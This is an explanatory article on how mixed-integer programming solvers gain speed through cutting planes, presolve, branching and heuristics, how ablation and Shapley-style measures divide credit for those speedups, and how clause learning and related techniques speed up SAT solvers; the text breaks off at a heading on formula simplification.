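Mixed-integer rounding, which George Nemhauser and Laurence Wolsey described in 1990, usually starts from the model's own constraints or sums of them. Suppose a factory has material for 1.5 batches and buys enough for s more. It makes x batches, a whole number, so x ≤ 1.5 + s. Mixed-integer rounding turns this into the cut x ≤ 1 + 2s, which removes the impossible plan of making 1.5 batches and buying nothing. The cut still allows the factory to make one batch without buying anything, or two after buying half a batch's worth. Rounding 1.5 down to 1 without doubling s would wrongly rule out the two-batch plan.

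For a constraint a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≤ b + s, where the xⱼ are non-negative whole numbers and s is non-negative but may be fractional, the formula is

Σ (⌊aⱼ⌋ + max(0, fⱼ − f) / (1 − f)) xⱼ ≤ ⌊b⌋ + s / (1 − f)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and f and fⱼ are the fractional parts of b and aⱼ. The result depends on how the constraint is scaled, so solvers try several multipliers. The formula leaves 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ ≤ 3 unchanged because every number is already whole, but dividing the constraint by 2 first gives the cut from the first example. Cornuéjols points out that mixed-integer rounding cuts turned out to be another form of Gomory's.

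Knapsack cover cuts come from capacity constraints. If a truck carries 15 tonnes and three crates weigh 5, 6 and 7 tonnes, it can take any two of them but not all three. The relaxation would load the first two and four sevenths of the third. The cover cut allows at most two of the three. More generally, if k items are too heavy together, at most k − 1 of them can be chosen. The solver looks for a group of items where the current fractional solution breaks this rule.

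### Solving, cutting and solving again

The solver optimizes the relaxation, looks for cuts that the optimum violates, adds some of them, and repeats. When the bound stops improving much, it splits the problem, and it may look for more cuts further down the tree. Gomory first ran this loop on a machine whose pinboard held 120 instructions. One board held the simplex method and another generated the cut, and Gomory swapped them by hand in every cycle. This setup could handle problems with four or five variables.

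Bixby describes a production-planning model that illustrates the combined effect of many cuts. CPLEX 5.0 (1997) needed 489,870 cases to solve it. CPLEX 11.0 (2007) added 215 cuts of four kinds, including 41 mixed-integer rounding cuts and 29 Gomory cuts, and needed 12 cases. Other parts of the solver had also improved, so the cuts may not explain the whole reduction.

Adding every available cut would be a mistake, because each one becomes another row in every later linear program, and there may be hundreds of thousands of those. Cuts that involve many variables are especially slow to process, because solvers get much of their speed from tables that are mostly zeros. Nearly parallel cuts remove almost the same points and make rounding errors worse. An error in a cut can even remove the true optimum, which Cornuéjols says happens once in a while. *How Good Are Sparse Cutting Planes?*, a set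 of slides by Dey, Molinaro and Wang, lists depth, parallelism, numerical stability and sparsity as criteria that successful solvers use to choose cuts.

How best to choose cuts is still an open problem (Dey and Molinaro, 2018, *Theoretical challenges towards cutting-plane selection*). *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut* (2026) constructs problems where choosing the cuts that improve the bound most, which seems the natural choice, leads to an exponentially larger tree than choosing the cuts that go deepest past the current fractional solution. In another of its constructions, a tiny change in the cuts' limits determines whether the solver has to examine one case or exponentially many. These are worst cases, but they help explain why solver running times depend so much on luck.

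### Presolve

Presolve begins before the solver has solved any relaxation. Many of its steps need only the smallest and largest values that the expression in a constraint can take, given the limits on each variable. *Presolving* (Berthold, 2024) uses the constraint 1 ≤ 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, where x₁ is 0 or 1 and x₂ is 0, 1 or 2. The expression 2x₁ + 2x₂ therefore lies between 0 and 6. If the upper limit were 7 instead of 3, the solver could delete that limit as redundant. If it were −1, the problem would have no solution.

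Next, the solver tightens the bounds. Since x₁ is at least 0, 2x₂ is at most 3, so x₂ is at most 1.5, and therefore at most 1 because it is an integer. Both variables are now 0 or 1. Tightening the coefficients turns the constraint into x₁ + x₂ = 1, so the solver can replace x₁ by 1 − x₂ everywhere, which removes one constraint and one variable.

*PaPILO* (Gleixner, Hoen and Gottwald, 2022), a paper on an open-source presolve library, gives a simple example of coefficient tightening. The problem is to maximise 2x₁ + x₂ subject to 7x₁ + 8x₂ ≤ 13, where both variables are 0 or 1.

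1. If x₁ is 0, the left side is at most 8, so 5 units of the limit go unused. Taking 5 off both the limit and the coefficient of x₁ gives 2x₁ + 8x₂ ≤ 8. Nothing changes when x₁ is 1, and when x₁ is 0 the constraint still has no effect.
2. If x₂ is 0, the left side is now at most 2, so 6 units go unused. Taking 6 off both the limit and the coefficient of x₂ gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2, or x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.

The allowed whole-number solutions are unchanged, but the relaxation's optimum has fallen from 2.75 to 2. Standard branch and bound needs five cases for the original and one for the new version.

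Cutting planes add constraints that are redundant for the whole-number problem but tighten the relaxation. *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming* (Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues, 2014) explains that deleting such constraints would do harm, so presolve looks for ones that are redundant even for the relaxation. An exact test would take one linear program per constraint, which is usually too slow, so the solver mostly relies on the quick comparison of a constraint's largest possible value with its limit.

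In probing, the solver sets a variable to 0 and works out the consequences, then does the same for 1. If one value leads to a contradiction, the solver fixes the variable at the other. If both values force the same limit on another variable, that limit always holds. Suppose a warehouse can ship up to 100 units to each of ten customers, and y is 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. The modeller might limit the shipments with x₁ + … + x₁₀ ≤ 1,000y. The relaxation allows fractional y, so it permits shipping 100 units to one customer with y = 0.1, paying only a tenth of the warehouse's running cost. By probing y = 0, the solver finds that every shipment must then be zero, so it can add xⱼ ≤ 100y for each customer, which requires y = 1 for the same shipment.

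Presolve can sometimes eliminate a search that would otherwise never end. In Bixby's example, the solver maximises x + y + z subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and z = 0, where x and y are unbounded integers. Without presolve, the relaxation starts at a point such as (0.5, 0) for x and y. Splitting on x leads to (0, 0.5), splitting on y to (−0.5, 1), then to (−1, 1.5), and so on forever. Each point has an objective value of 0.5, but the best integer solution has a value of 0, so the gap never closes. Presolve can settle the problem in one step by rounding the constraint to x + y ≤ 0. It could also remove z, which leaves an objective that must be an integer, so the solver can round the bound of 0.5 down to 0.

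One reduction often makes another possible, so solvers run presolve in rounds. PaPILO has 17 routines, grouped into three classes by speed. It starts with the fastest, such as bound and coefficient tightening, and repeats them as long as they change the problem enough. Then it tries slower ones, such as probing, and returns to the fastest if the slower ones succeed.

Presolve and cutting planes also overlap. Berthold lists dividing by a common factor and then rounding as a presolve step, which would solve the three-variable example before the solver looked for any cuts. Presolve can merge the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≤ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 into x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, which is the same inequality again.

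### Choosing the variable to split on

In the two-variable problem, splitting on y lowers the bound from 41.25 to 41 on one side and 39 on the other. Splitting on x gives 41.11 and 39, which is slightly worse, and that search took nine linear programs instead of seven. Strong branching, an idea from the 1990s, makes this comparison before each split by solving the relaxations on both sides for several candidate variables. This produces small trees but requires solving many extra linear programs.

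Pseudo-costs, from the 1970s, are a substitute for strong branching that take less computation. The solver records how much the bound fell in earlier splits per unit that the variable was rounded. Raising y from 3.75 to 4 lowered the bound by 0.25, or 1 per unit, and lowering y to 3 lowered it by 2.25, or 3 per unit. The solver averages these figures to predict the effect of later splits. It has no records at the top of the tree, where the choice matters most, so reliability branching (2005) uses strong branching until a variable has enough history. Koch, Martin and Pfetsch report that splitting on the variable furthest from a whole number does no better than choosing at random.

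Dey and others found problems where even strong branching produces an exponentially larger tree than the best possible choices would, according to *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*.

### Finding good solutions early

Branch and bound can discard a case only by comparing it with a solution it already has. If the solver had started the two-variable problem with the solution worth 40, it could have stopped after five linear programs. It would not have needed to split the case with a bound of 40.56, which can contain nothing better than 40.

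Primal heuristics are quick methods for finding such solutions, though they may fail. Some round the relaxation's optimum to whole numbers. Others "dive", fixing one variable at a time and solving the relaxation again after each. Others fix most variables at their values in a good solution and solve the much smaller problem that remains. Solvers in the 1970s already had simple heuristics. According to Bixby, solvers since 1998 try about a dozen at the start and repeat the ones that work.

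A good solution also helps the solver fix variables. Suppose the solver is minimising cost, the relaxation's bound is 100, and the best known solution costs 104. If raising a variable from 0 to 1 would add at least 5 to the bound, any solution with that variable at 1 costs at least 105, so the solver can fix the variable at 0.

### Solving each relaxation quickly

The dual simplex method makes each case faster to solve but doesn't reduce the number of cases. After a split or a new cut, the old optimum violates the new constraint, but its value is still a valid bound. Dual simplex starts from that point and usually needs few steps to satisfy every constraint again. In the production-planning run with CPLEX 5.0, the solver took about 7.9 million simplex steps for 489,870 cases, or 16 per case. The first relaxation has no earlier optimum to start from, and Berthold notes that it often takes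 100 to 1,000 times as many steps as a later one.

For one large scheduling model in Bixby's slides, the first relaxation took 18 hours to solve, but 1,710 cases took 92 days, or about 1.3 hours each. Solving every relaxation from scratch at 18 hours each would have taken about three and a half years.

### From idea to commercial solver

Most of these ideas are much older than their use in commercial solvers:

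| Idea | First description | Standard in commercial solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Dual simplex | 1954 | 1970s within the search tree, about 1990 for linear programs in general |
| Branch and bound | 1960 | Mid-1960s |
| Gomory mixed-integer cuts | 1960 | 1998–1999 |
| Pseudo-costs | About 1970 | 1970s |
| Knapsack cover cuts | 1975 | 1998–2002 |
| Presolve | 1975 | About 1980 for linear programs, 1998 for mixed-integer ones |
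| Mixed-integer rounding | 1990 | 1998–2002 |

Gomory's cuts took the longest to come into use. In 1963 Gomory wrote that the mixed-integer version was "almost completely computationally untested", and thirty years later that was still true. Even so, researchers regarded the cuts as elegant but useless. The 1958 version had been discouraging because some problems took far too long to run, and textbooks repeated that such methods needed far too many cuts. Meanwhile, cuts designed for one kind of problem worked very well. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson had used them in 1954 to solve a travelling-salesman problem with more than 40 cities, and by the early 1990s others had taken this approach much further.

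Gomory cuts also faced a theoretical objection: a cut from one part of the search tree may be wrong in another, because it can depend on the splits made along the way. In *Gomory cuts revisited* (1996), Egon Balas, Sebastian Ceria, Gérard Cornuéjols and N. Natraj showed that a simple adjustment makes such a cut valid everywhere. Their experiments had begun in 1993, when Cornuéjols persuaded Ceria, then a doctoral student, to try the cuts on public test problems. Branch and bound with Gomory cuts solved 86% of these problems, compared with 55% without the cuts. One referee saw nothing new in the paper, and another distrusted the results and asked for the code. The associate editor recommended rejection, but the editor overruled this.

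Cornuéjols gives three reasons why the cuts now worked. The team added a cut for every suitable row at once, whereas Gomory had added them one at a time. It also combined cutting with branching, and linear programming codes had become more stable.

Commercial developers were slow to adopt other cuts and presolve methods too, even after successful demonstrations. In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg modified IBM's own commercial code and solved real problems that had seemed intractable. Tony Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with another commercial code in 1987. But commercial solvers kept the basic mixed-integer methods of the 1970s. Bixby thinks those methods held the field back because they worked well enough. A research code called MINTO, from about 1991, was the first general-purpose solver to use cutting planes systematically. Commercial solvers changed with CPLEX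 6.5, which Bixby dates to 1998 and Cornuéjols to 1999. Its developers went through thirty years of published theory and built in as much as they could.

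## How much of the mixed-integer speedup belongs to each technique?

In the tests that CPLEX's developers published, cutting planes made the largest difference and presolve came second. The 2002 version was 54 times slower on average with all cutting planes switched off, and 11 times slower without presolve. Each number is a removal factor, meaning the running time without a component divided by the running time with it, with everything else left on. Removal factors generally don't multiply to the total speedup, so they can't be read as shares of it. They depend heavily on the test models and on what else the solver contains.

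### Switching off one component at a time

The figures of 54 and 11 come from Bixby and others (2004), whose results Cornuéjols summarises. They ran CPLEX on 106 models with each feature on and then off. Bixby's slides *1000X MIP Tricks* (2012) give a second list of factors, apparently measured the same way, for 78 models that CPLEX could not solve before version 6.5 but could then solve in less than 1,000 seconds.

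| Component | Factor on 106 models, 2002 version | Factor on 78 models newly solvable with CPLEX 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes | 54 | 33.3 |
| Presolve | 11 | 7.7 |
| Variable selection | 3 | 2.7 |
| Node presolve | – | 1.3 |
| Heuristics | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Dive probing | – | 1.1 |

Node presolve repeats some of the quick presolve steps, mainly bound tightening, on later subproblems in the search. *Progress in computational mixed integer programming* (Bixby and Rothberg, 2007) examined the presolve that runs before the search. It found that the solver became about ten times slower without this presolve and that only cutting planes mattered more, according to *Progress in presolving for mixed integer programming* (Gamrath, Koch and colleagues, 2015).

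A solver always has to split on some variable, so "switching off" variable selection can only mean using a simpler rule, and the factor of 3 depends on how bad that rule is. The factor for heuristics is only 1.5 partly because the test measured total computing time. Even if a heuristic finds the best solution at once, the solver still has to prove that nothing better exists. In the two-variable problem solved by hand earlier, starting with the best solution would have saved only two of the seven linear programs. Heuristics may matter far more to a user who stops at the first good schedule.

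The new version succeeded on all 78 models and the older ones failed on them, so the sample is biased towards whatever was new in CPLEX 6.5. Some models will also be on the list because the complete solver happened to make good choices on them. Any change to the solver, even a harmless one, tends to lose that luck and so looks like a loss of performance. This could account for a factor of 1.1, but hardly for one of 33.

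A fairer rule keeps every model on which at least one of the two solvers was slow. In the earlier example of two equally good solvers, keeping only the models on which the first was slow made the second look ten times faster. Under this rule, the two solvers' lucky runs offset each other and the average ratio is 1, the correct value.

### The eight families of cuts

CPLEX had eight kinds of cutting planes in 2002. Bixby and others also switched these off one at a time, leaving the other seven on:

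| Family | What the cuts use | Removal factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gomory mixed-integer | Rows of the solved relaxation | 2.5 |
| Mixed-integer rounding | Constraints of the model, or sums of them | 1.8 |
| Knapsack cover | Items that are too heavy together | 1.4 |
| Flow cover | Flows that need an open route or site, combined with a capacity limit | 1.2 |
| Implied bounds | A limit on one variable that follows from the value of another | 1.2 |
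| Path | Flows along a chain, such as stock carried from month to month | 1.04 |
| Clique | Groups of options of which at most one can be chosen | 1.02 |
| GUB cover | Knapsack covers in which some items also exclude each other | 1.02 |

Gomory's cuts came out on top. With all seven other families in place, adding them still made the solver 2.5 times faster.

The factors at the bottom of the table are hard to interpret. If a technique speeds up a share q of the models by a factor g and does nothing for the rest, its factor over the whole set is g^q. A factor of 1.02 could therefore mean that clique cuts speed up every model by 2%, or that they double the speed on three of the 106 models. It could also be due to chance. If chance typically changes the ratio of two running times by a factor of 1.5, the average over 106 models is uncertain by about 4%, which is as large as the last three effects.

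### Two techniques and three ways to divide the credit

Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds with neither of two techniques, 20 seconds with A alone, 25 seconds with B alone, and 10 seconds with both. Together they make it ten times faster. How much of that speedup is due to A?

| Method | Factor for A | Factor for B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full solver | 25 / 10 = 2.5 | 20 / 10 = 2 | 5 |
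| Add it to the bare solver | 100 / 20 = 5 | 100 / 25 = 4 | 20 |
| Average over both orders | 3.5 | 2.8 | 10 |

The removal factors multiply to only 5 because A and B partly do the same work. When A is removed, B still does some of what A did, so the slowdown understates A's effect. Adding each technique to the bare solver overstates their combined effect because it counts the shared work twice, and the product is 20.

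Adding the techniques one at a time gives the right total, but each technique's share depends on the order. If A is added first, it gets a factor of 5 and B gets 2. If B is added first, B gets 4 and A gets 2.5. The product is 10 in both cases.

The last row of the table averages over the orders. This average is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the participants. Speedups multiply, so their logarithms have to be averaged, which is the same as taking geometric means. A gets √(5 × 2.5), or about 3.5, and B gets √(4 × 2), or about 2.8. Before rounding, the two multiply to exactly 10. On the logarithmic scale, A gets 55% of the credit and B gets 45%.

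For n techniques, let T(S) be the running time with only the techniques in the set S switched on. The logarithm of technique i's factor is the average, over all possible orders, of

log T(S) − log T(S with i added)

where S contains the techniques that come before i in that order. This requires a running time for every combination, and there are 2ⁿ of them. The four main components of the 2002 test would need 16 versions of the solver, and the eight families of cuts would need 256. The published factors for the cuts come from only ten of those versions: one with everything on, one with all cuts off, and eight with a single family missing. Testing a random sample of orders would give an estimate for less work.

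The Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit, and other questions need other measures. If A and B were exact duplicates, and each could deliver the whole tenfold gain alone, both would have a removal factor of 1 and a Shapley factor of about 3.2. The removal factor is more useful to a developer deciding which code to delete, because deleting either one alone would not slow the solver.

Techniques can also help each other. Suppose solving takes 100 seconds with neither technique, 50 with A alone, 80 with B alone, and again 10 with both. The removal factors are 8 for A and 5 for B. Their product is 40, four times the true joint gain of 10, because removing either technique also makes the other less effective. The factors from adding each technique first are only 2 for A and 1.25 for B, and the Shapley factors are 4 and 2.5.

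On balance, the techniques substitute for one another if their removal factors multiply to less than the joint gain, and reinforce one another if the product is greater.

### Do cuts and presolve replace or reinforce one another?

The slowdowns from switching off each of the eight families of cuts separately multiply to a factor of 9.8. Switching off all cuts at once slowed the solver by a factor of 54, so the families can mostly substitute for one another. The remaining factor of 5.5 can't be assigned to any single family, because it appears only when several are switched off together. On a logarithmic scale, the separate slowdowns account for 57% of the total.

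The overlap is expected from the mathematics. The two most valuable families are Gomory cuts and mixed-integer rounding cuts, and mixed-integer rounding cuts turned out to be another form of Gomory cuts, so a solver that loses one family can often find a similar cut with the other. GUB covers are a refinement of knapsack covers, so it is unsurprising that removing them barely slows the solver as long as knapsack covers remain.

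Timeouts are unlikely to have produced this result. If some runs without any cuts reached a time limit, the true factor for all cuts is higher than 54 and the gap is even wider. But the comparison measures only the net effect across all eight families, and some pairs may well help each other.

So 2.5 is probably too low a measure of what Gomory cuts can do. The 1990s experiments that revived them came closer to measuring the effect of adding a technique first, because they compared plain branch and bound with branch and bound plus Gomory cuts. Cornuéjols recalls that, on the problems both versions solved, the version with cuts was faster on average and at least ten times faster in a couple of cases. Those experiments used different models and an older solver, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2.5.

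The question is open for the four main components. Their factors multiply to about 2,700 (54 × 11 × 3 × 1.5), but the published results include no run with all four switched off. The speedups from CPLEX 5.0 to CPLEX 8.0 are far lower, at 12 overall and 528 on hard models, but they can't replace that run because version 5.0 didn't have all four components switched off and the models were different.

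In the earlier warehouse problem, cuts can do some of the same work as presolve. Bixby lists replacing one joint shipping limit with a separate limit for each customer under presolve, but implied bound cuts can add the same separate limits later. If presolve is switched off, the cuts may therefore recover part of its effect, and presolve's factor of 11 would leave that part out.

It is also easy to find techniques that reinforce each other. Koch and colleagues point out that when one presolve step removes some variables, another step can often remove more. Bixby describes a model called b_ball, in which the solver maximises a variable that may take fractional values, but other constraints force its best value to be a multiple of one half. A solver that detects this can round every bound down to a multiple of one half and finish the search almost immediately. The running time fell from more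 than 10,000 seconds to 0.01. Detecting the pattern saves time only because other parts of the solver can use it. Bixby says that recognising such hidden whole-number variables also helps with cuts and with tightening bounds.

### Large effects on a few models

Many techniques greatly speed up a few problems and have no effect on most. Bixby gives a small example: minimise x + y subject to 1,913x + 1,867y = 3,618,894, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers. Without special treatment, the solver has to check 1,942 cases, about one for each value y could take.

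Presolve can use number theory to avoid the search entirely, without solving a single linear program. Since 1,913x is a multiple of 1,913, the rest of the equation determines the remainder when y is divided by 1,913. That remainder is 1,009, so y must be 1,009, 2,922 or a larger number in the same series. Only 1,009 is small enough to fit the equation, which gives x = 907.

The method affects less than 3% of models. The solve time for one of them fell from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.05 seconds, but Bixby calls the overall impact small. Even if the method made 3% of models a thousand times faster, the formula g^q would give an average speedup of only 1.23.

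Another trick removes overlap between the two sides of a split. Suppose a yes/no variable b determines which of two quantities, x or y, may be positive. After a split on b, both sides allow the solution x = y = 0, so the solver may search it twice. Requiring x to be at least 1 on one side removes the duplication. Of 510 test models, 35 contained such overlaps. The median gain on those 35 was about 1%, but the solution time for one fell from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.01, a speedup of at least a million times. That model alone would raise the geometric mean speedup for the 35 to nearly 1.5, even if none of the others had improved, but it adds less than 3% to the mean for all 510. Bixby remarks that such cases make it hard to quote a mean for a small set.

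The solver may even switch to another algorithm. The markshare models have fewer than 100 yes/no variables and only a handful of constraints, but branch and cut does very badly on them. Gurobi's developers added a routine that recognises these models and solves them by dynamic programming, which builds a table of the totals that can be reached and uses it to rule out choices early. The time to solve one instance fell from 1,347 seconds to 0.74. On a test set with no such models, the routine has a removal factor of 1.

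For the same reason, a single technique can have quite different factors on different collections. Gamrath and colleagues added three presolve steps to the open-source solver SCIP:

- The first looks at variables that may be fractional and appear in only one constraint. It sorts them by how much they improve the objective per unit of the limit they use up, and fixes the best ones at their maximum when there is certain to be room.
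- The second compares pairs of variables. If x costs no more than y and uses no more of any limit, there is always an optimal solution in which x is at its maximum or y at its minimum, which often lets the solver fix one of them.
- The third looks for parts of the problem that share no constraints and solves them separately. If each of two parts needs 1,000 cases, a search that treats them as one problem could in the worst case need a million.

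On a set of real supply-chain problems, the three steps together almost halved the solving time. On the public MIPLIB problems, they sped up the instances they affected by 20%. Steps like the first one can do little on most MIPLIB instances but often apply in supply-chain planning. The value of the same code therefore depends on which problems the user needs to solve.

The measured speedup also depends on how hard the models are. CPLEX 12.10 improved its version of Benders decomposition, a method that splits a problem into a main part and subproblems and passes constraints from the subproblems back to the main part. IBM reports that the new version was 1.93 times faster on models that took more than one second, 2.04 times faster on those over ten seconds, and 2.78 times faster on those over 100 seconds.

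### Why the speedup of 50 has no breakdown

Koch and colleagues considered how to divide their roughly 50-fold speedup among techniques, but decided for three reasons that there was "no easy and meaningful answer".

The first obstacle is that companies don't disclose exactly which features they added to their solvers, so outsiders can't list the techniques whose shares of the speedup they want to measure.

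The second is that they compared virtual best solvers, which take the fastest solver's time on each problem. Suppose solver P needs 10 seconds for a problem with cuts and 500 without, while solver Q needs 20. Removing P's cuts makes P 50 times slower, but the virtual best solver's time only doubles, from 10 seconds to Q's 20. The measured value of P's cuts would depend on how fast the other solvers were on that problem.

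Their third reason is that features interact. Some support each other, so their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. But often, when one feature is turned off, the others provide part of its effect.

The first two obstacles are practical, and a developer with access to a single solver's code doesn't face them. The third remains, but the speedup can still be divided, given a stated rule, such as a particular order of techniques or a Shapley average, and many more runs than a simple ablation. The result would still describe only one solver on one set of models.

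### Why an ablation can't recover the history

A removal factor measures how much a technique adds to everything else in the finished solver. The technique's historical contribution is the speedup it gave when it was introduced. The two are certain to match only for the latest addition, and only if nothing else has changed since. In the first example above, suppose A was introduced before B, so that A gave a fivefold speedup and B later gave a twofold one. Removing each technique from the finished solver gives the correct factor of 2 for B, but 2.5 instead of 5 for A.

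Tests that remove techniques from a modern solver can miss the past contribution of superseded ones. By 2012 primal simplex was rarely the fastest method for linear programs, so removing it would slow a modern solver little on most models, even though its improvements helped users a great deal for years.

Some advances are missing from the table. In Bixby's test of successive CPLEX releases, version 3.0 was nearly 5.5 times faster than version 2.1, which he attributes to the dual simplex method reaching maturity, and version 6.5 was more than ten times faster than its predecessor. The ablations measure cuts, presolve, branching and heuristics, all of which depend on the code that solves linear programs. Researchers can't switch that code off because the solver wouldn't work without it. They could replace it with an older version, but the result would mix the effect of solving linear programs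 more slowly with the effect of cuts failing because the older code is less stable.

That second effect was important for Gomory's cuts. Cornuéjols attributes their success in the 1990s partly to more stable linear programming codes. An ablation assigns the whole gain to the cuts, although they might have stayed unpopular without better linear programming.

The components also change over time. "Cutting planes" in a current solver includes many years of work on which cuts to generate, which to keep, and how to avoid rounding errors. Switching cuts off removes all of that work at once. Developers also tuned the remaining presolve routines, branching rules and default settings with cuts on. The resulting solver differs from any that existed before cuts came into use, and it may well be worse than one that developers had spent years tuning without them.

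The two kinds of measurement gave very different results for CPLEX 6.5. The release as a whole brought a speedup of a little over ten in Bixby's test, but the removal factor for cutting planes alone on the 78 newly solvable models was 33.3, and the six factors in that list multiply to about 1,100. Most of the difference is probably because the release test also included models that the old version could already solve.

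Measuring each technique's historical contribution properly would mean adding the changes to the old code one at a time, in the order they arrived, and running every intermediate version on the same models. The release tests come closest, but each release combines many changes. The largest jump, in CPLEX 6.5, is the hardest to divide because that release introduced so many ideas at once.

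## How does clause learning shorten a SAT search, and what was added to it?

Clause learning shortens a SAT search because the clause learned from one dead end also rules out every other part of the search that would fail for the same reason. The saving depends on the formula and can be exponential. Most later additions either help the solver learn more useful clauses or make each step faster.

### What plain backtracking wastes

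Take a large formula that contains these two clauses:

(not a or not b or c) and (not a or not b or not c)

If a and b are both true, the first clause forces c to be true, which makes the second clause false. Suppose the solver guesses that a is true, then guesses values for k variables unrelated to these clauses, and only then guesses that b is true. With plain backtracking (DPLL), it reaches the conflict, changes b to false and continues.

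This does little harm if the search succeeds with b false. But suppose the formula also contains

(not a or b or d) and (not a or b or not d)

Now b can't be false either while a is true, so the mistake was guessing that a is true. Plain backtracking changes its latest guess first, so it tries all 2^k combinations of the k unrelated variables before it gets back to a, and runs into both conflicts each time. With k = 20, that makes about two million conflicts.

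A solver with clause learning needs only two conflicts. After the first, it combines the two clauses responsible. Either value of c satisfies only one of them, so the rest of the other must be true, which gives the new clause (not a or not b). The solver adds this clause and jumps back over all k unrelated variables to its guess about a. The new clause then forces b to be false, which forces d to be true, and the last clause fails. From this second conflict, the solver learns that a must be false.

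Combining clauses in this way is called resolution. From (A or x) and (B or not x), where A and B stand for the rest of each clause, it derives (A or B). Learned clauses follow logically from the formula, so adding them never removes a solution. If the solver reaches a conflict that doesn't depend on any guess, the formula has no solution.

*Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal, 2011) traces clause learning to older AI research in which a program worked out why an attempt had failed and added the explanation as a constraint. João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah built clause learning into the SAT solver GRASP in 1996.

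### Finding the cause of a conflict

In practice a guess often sets off a long chain of forced values, and the solver can learn several different clauses from the same conflict. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, give an example, shown here with simpler names. The solver's second guess was that p is false, its third that q is false, and its fifth that r is false. The fifth guess has these consequences:

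| Clause | Consequence |
|---|---|
| (r or q or not s) | s is false |
| (r or not t) | t is false |
| (s or t or u) | u is true |
| (not u or not v) | v is false |
| (p or not u or not w) | w is false |
| (v or w) | Conflict |

The solver records which clause forced each value. This information forms the implication graph, which has an arrow from each value to every value it helped to force. The solver works backwards through the graph to find the cause of the conflict. It starts with the failed clause, (v or w), and resolves it with the clause that forced v, which gives (not u or w). Resolving that with the clause that forced w gives (not u or p).

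The solver stops here because u is the only variable in the clause that got its value after the fifth guess. Every path from that guess to the conflict runs through u, which makes u a "unique implication point", the first one the solver reaches on its way back. If the solver continued back to r, it would get the longer clause (p or q or r). A clause on m variables rules out one in 2^m assignments, so the shorter clause rules out a quarter of them and the longer one only an eighth.

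The new clause also determines how far to jump back. Because p has been false since the second guess, u must be false from that point on. The solver therefore undoes its third, fourth and fifth guesses, a step called backjumping, and sets u to false. GRASP learned several clauses from each conflict and at first stayed at the fifth guess. Chaff, a solver from 2001, learned only the clause from the first such point and always jumped back. According to Marques-Silva and colleagues, Chaff's approach can lead to more backtracking in total but creates far fewer clauses, and most later solvers have copied it.

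MiniSat, which first appeared in 2003, shortens learned clauses further. Suppose a solver has learned the clause (not a or not b or not g) and also has the clause (not a or g). Whenever a is true, g must be true, so "not g" adds nothing to the learned clause and the solver can drop it. Each variable it drops doubles the number of assignments that the clause rules out.

### Making each step cheaper

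Each learned clause adds to the work of unit propagation, the step that fills in forced values. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues found in *Chaff* that propagation took more than 90% of the running time on most problems. Older solvers kept a count for each clause and updated it whenever one of the clause's conditions, or literals, failed. A clause with ten literals could need nine updates before it forced a value.

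Chaff instead watches two literals in each clause that are not yet false. As long as neither becomes false, the clause can't force a value, so the solver ignores it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for a replacement in the same clause. If it finds none, the other watched literal must be true. The solver doesn't need to change the watched literals when it undoes a guess, so backtracking takes very little computation.

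Watched literals don't change the search, so their direct gain is limited. If propagation takes 90% of the time, doubling its speed makes the solver 1.8 times faster, and even eliminating that time would make it only ten times faster. But watched literals also made other changes practical. Because they made backtracking fast, Chaff could jump back after every conflict. Chaff also needed a new rule for choosing its guesses, because older rules relied on how many literals in each clause were still open, which a solver with watched literals no longer tracks. Restoring the old counts would measure the time that watched literals save, but not their contribution to the new rule.

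Solvers also save time by deleting learned clauses, since propagating long ones can take more time than they save in search. The solver Glucose, which won the SAT competition in 2011 and 2012, decides which clauses to keep by counting how many different guesses their values depend on. In the example above, the values in (not u or p) belong to two guesses and those in (p or q or r) to three, so the first clause scores better. The score is a useful guide if variables that get their values together tend to do so again. In *Decision levels are stable*, Nieuwenhuis, Lozano and colleagues (2020) call this tendency "stickiness" and measure it for each pair of literals.

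### Choosing what to guess

Chaff's new rule, VSIDS, favours variables from recent conflicts. Each literal has a counter that goes up by one when the solver learns a clause containing it. From time to time the solver divides all the counters by a constant, so that old conflicts lose weight, and it always guesses the literal with the highest count. MiniSat's version gives each variable a score q after conflict number t:

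q(t) = b(t) + δ × q(t − 1)

Here b(t) is 1 if the variable took part in the conflict and 0 otherwise. MiniSat sets δ to 0.95, so a conflict loses half its weight after about 14 more conflicts. In the first example, a and b gain points at the first conflict while the k unrelated variables gain none, so a solver that restarted would guess a and b first. Moskewicz and colleagues report that VSIDS made Chaff about ten times faster on the hardest problems without slowing it on easier ones.

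Solvers often restart thousands of times on one formula. A restart undoes every guess but keeps the learned clauses and the scores. Restarts were originally meant to limit bad luck, because one poor early guess can make the search take exponentially longer. Huang argues in *The Effect of Restarts on the Efficiency of Clause Learning* that results about restarts in ordinary search do not carry over directly to solvers with clause learning. According to Marques-Silva and colleagues' summary of Huang's explanation, the current scores determine which variables the solver would now guess first, but without a restart it remains tied to guesses it made with older scores.

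Restarts and backjumps can also discard useful progress, such as values that already satisfy an unrelated part of the formula. Phase saving prevents much of this loss by giving a variable its last value whenever the solver guesses it again. RSat won the 2007 competition with phase saving and rapid restarts, and both became standard.

Formulas with solutions turned out to need different treatment from those without. Since 2016, many leading solvers have alternated between a mode with few restarts, for finding solutions, and a mode with many, for proving that none exists. Biere and colleagues note that this contradicts the earlier belief that restarts mainly help on formulas with solutions.

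CaDiCaL (2019) and Kissat (2020) added two more ways of choosing values. With target phases, the solver saves the largest set of values it has reached without a conflict and tries to return to it. Local search starts from a complete assignment and flips one variable at a time to reduce the number of failed clauses. Local search can't prove that a formula has no solution, but the main search can use its values as guesses.

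### Simplifying the formula
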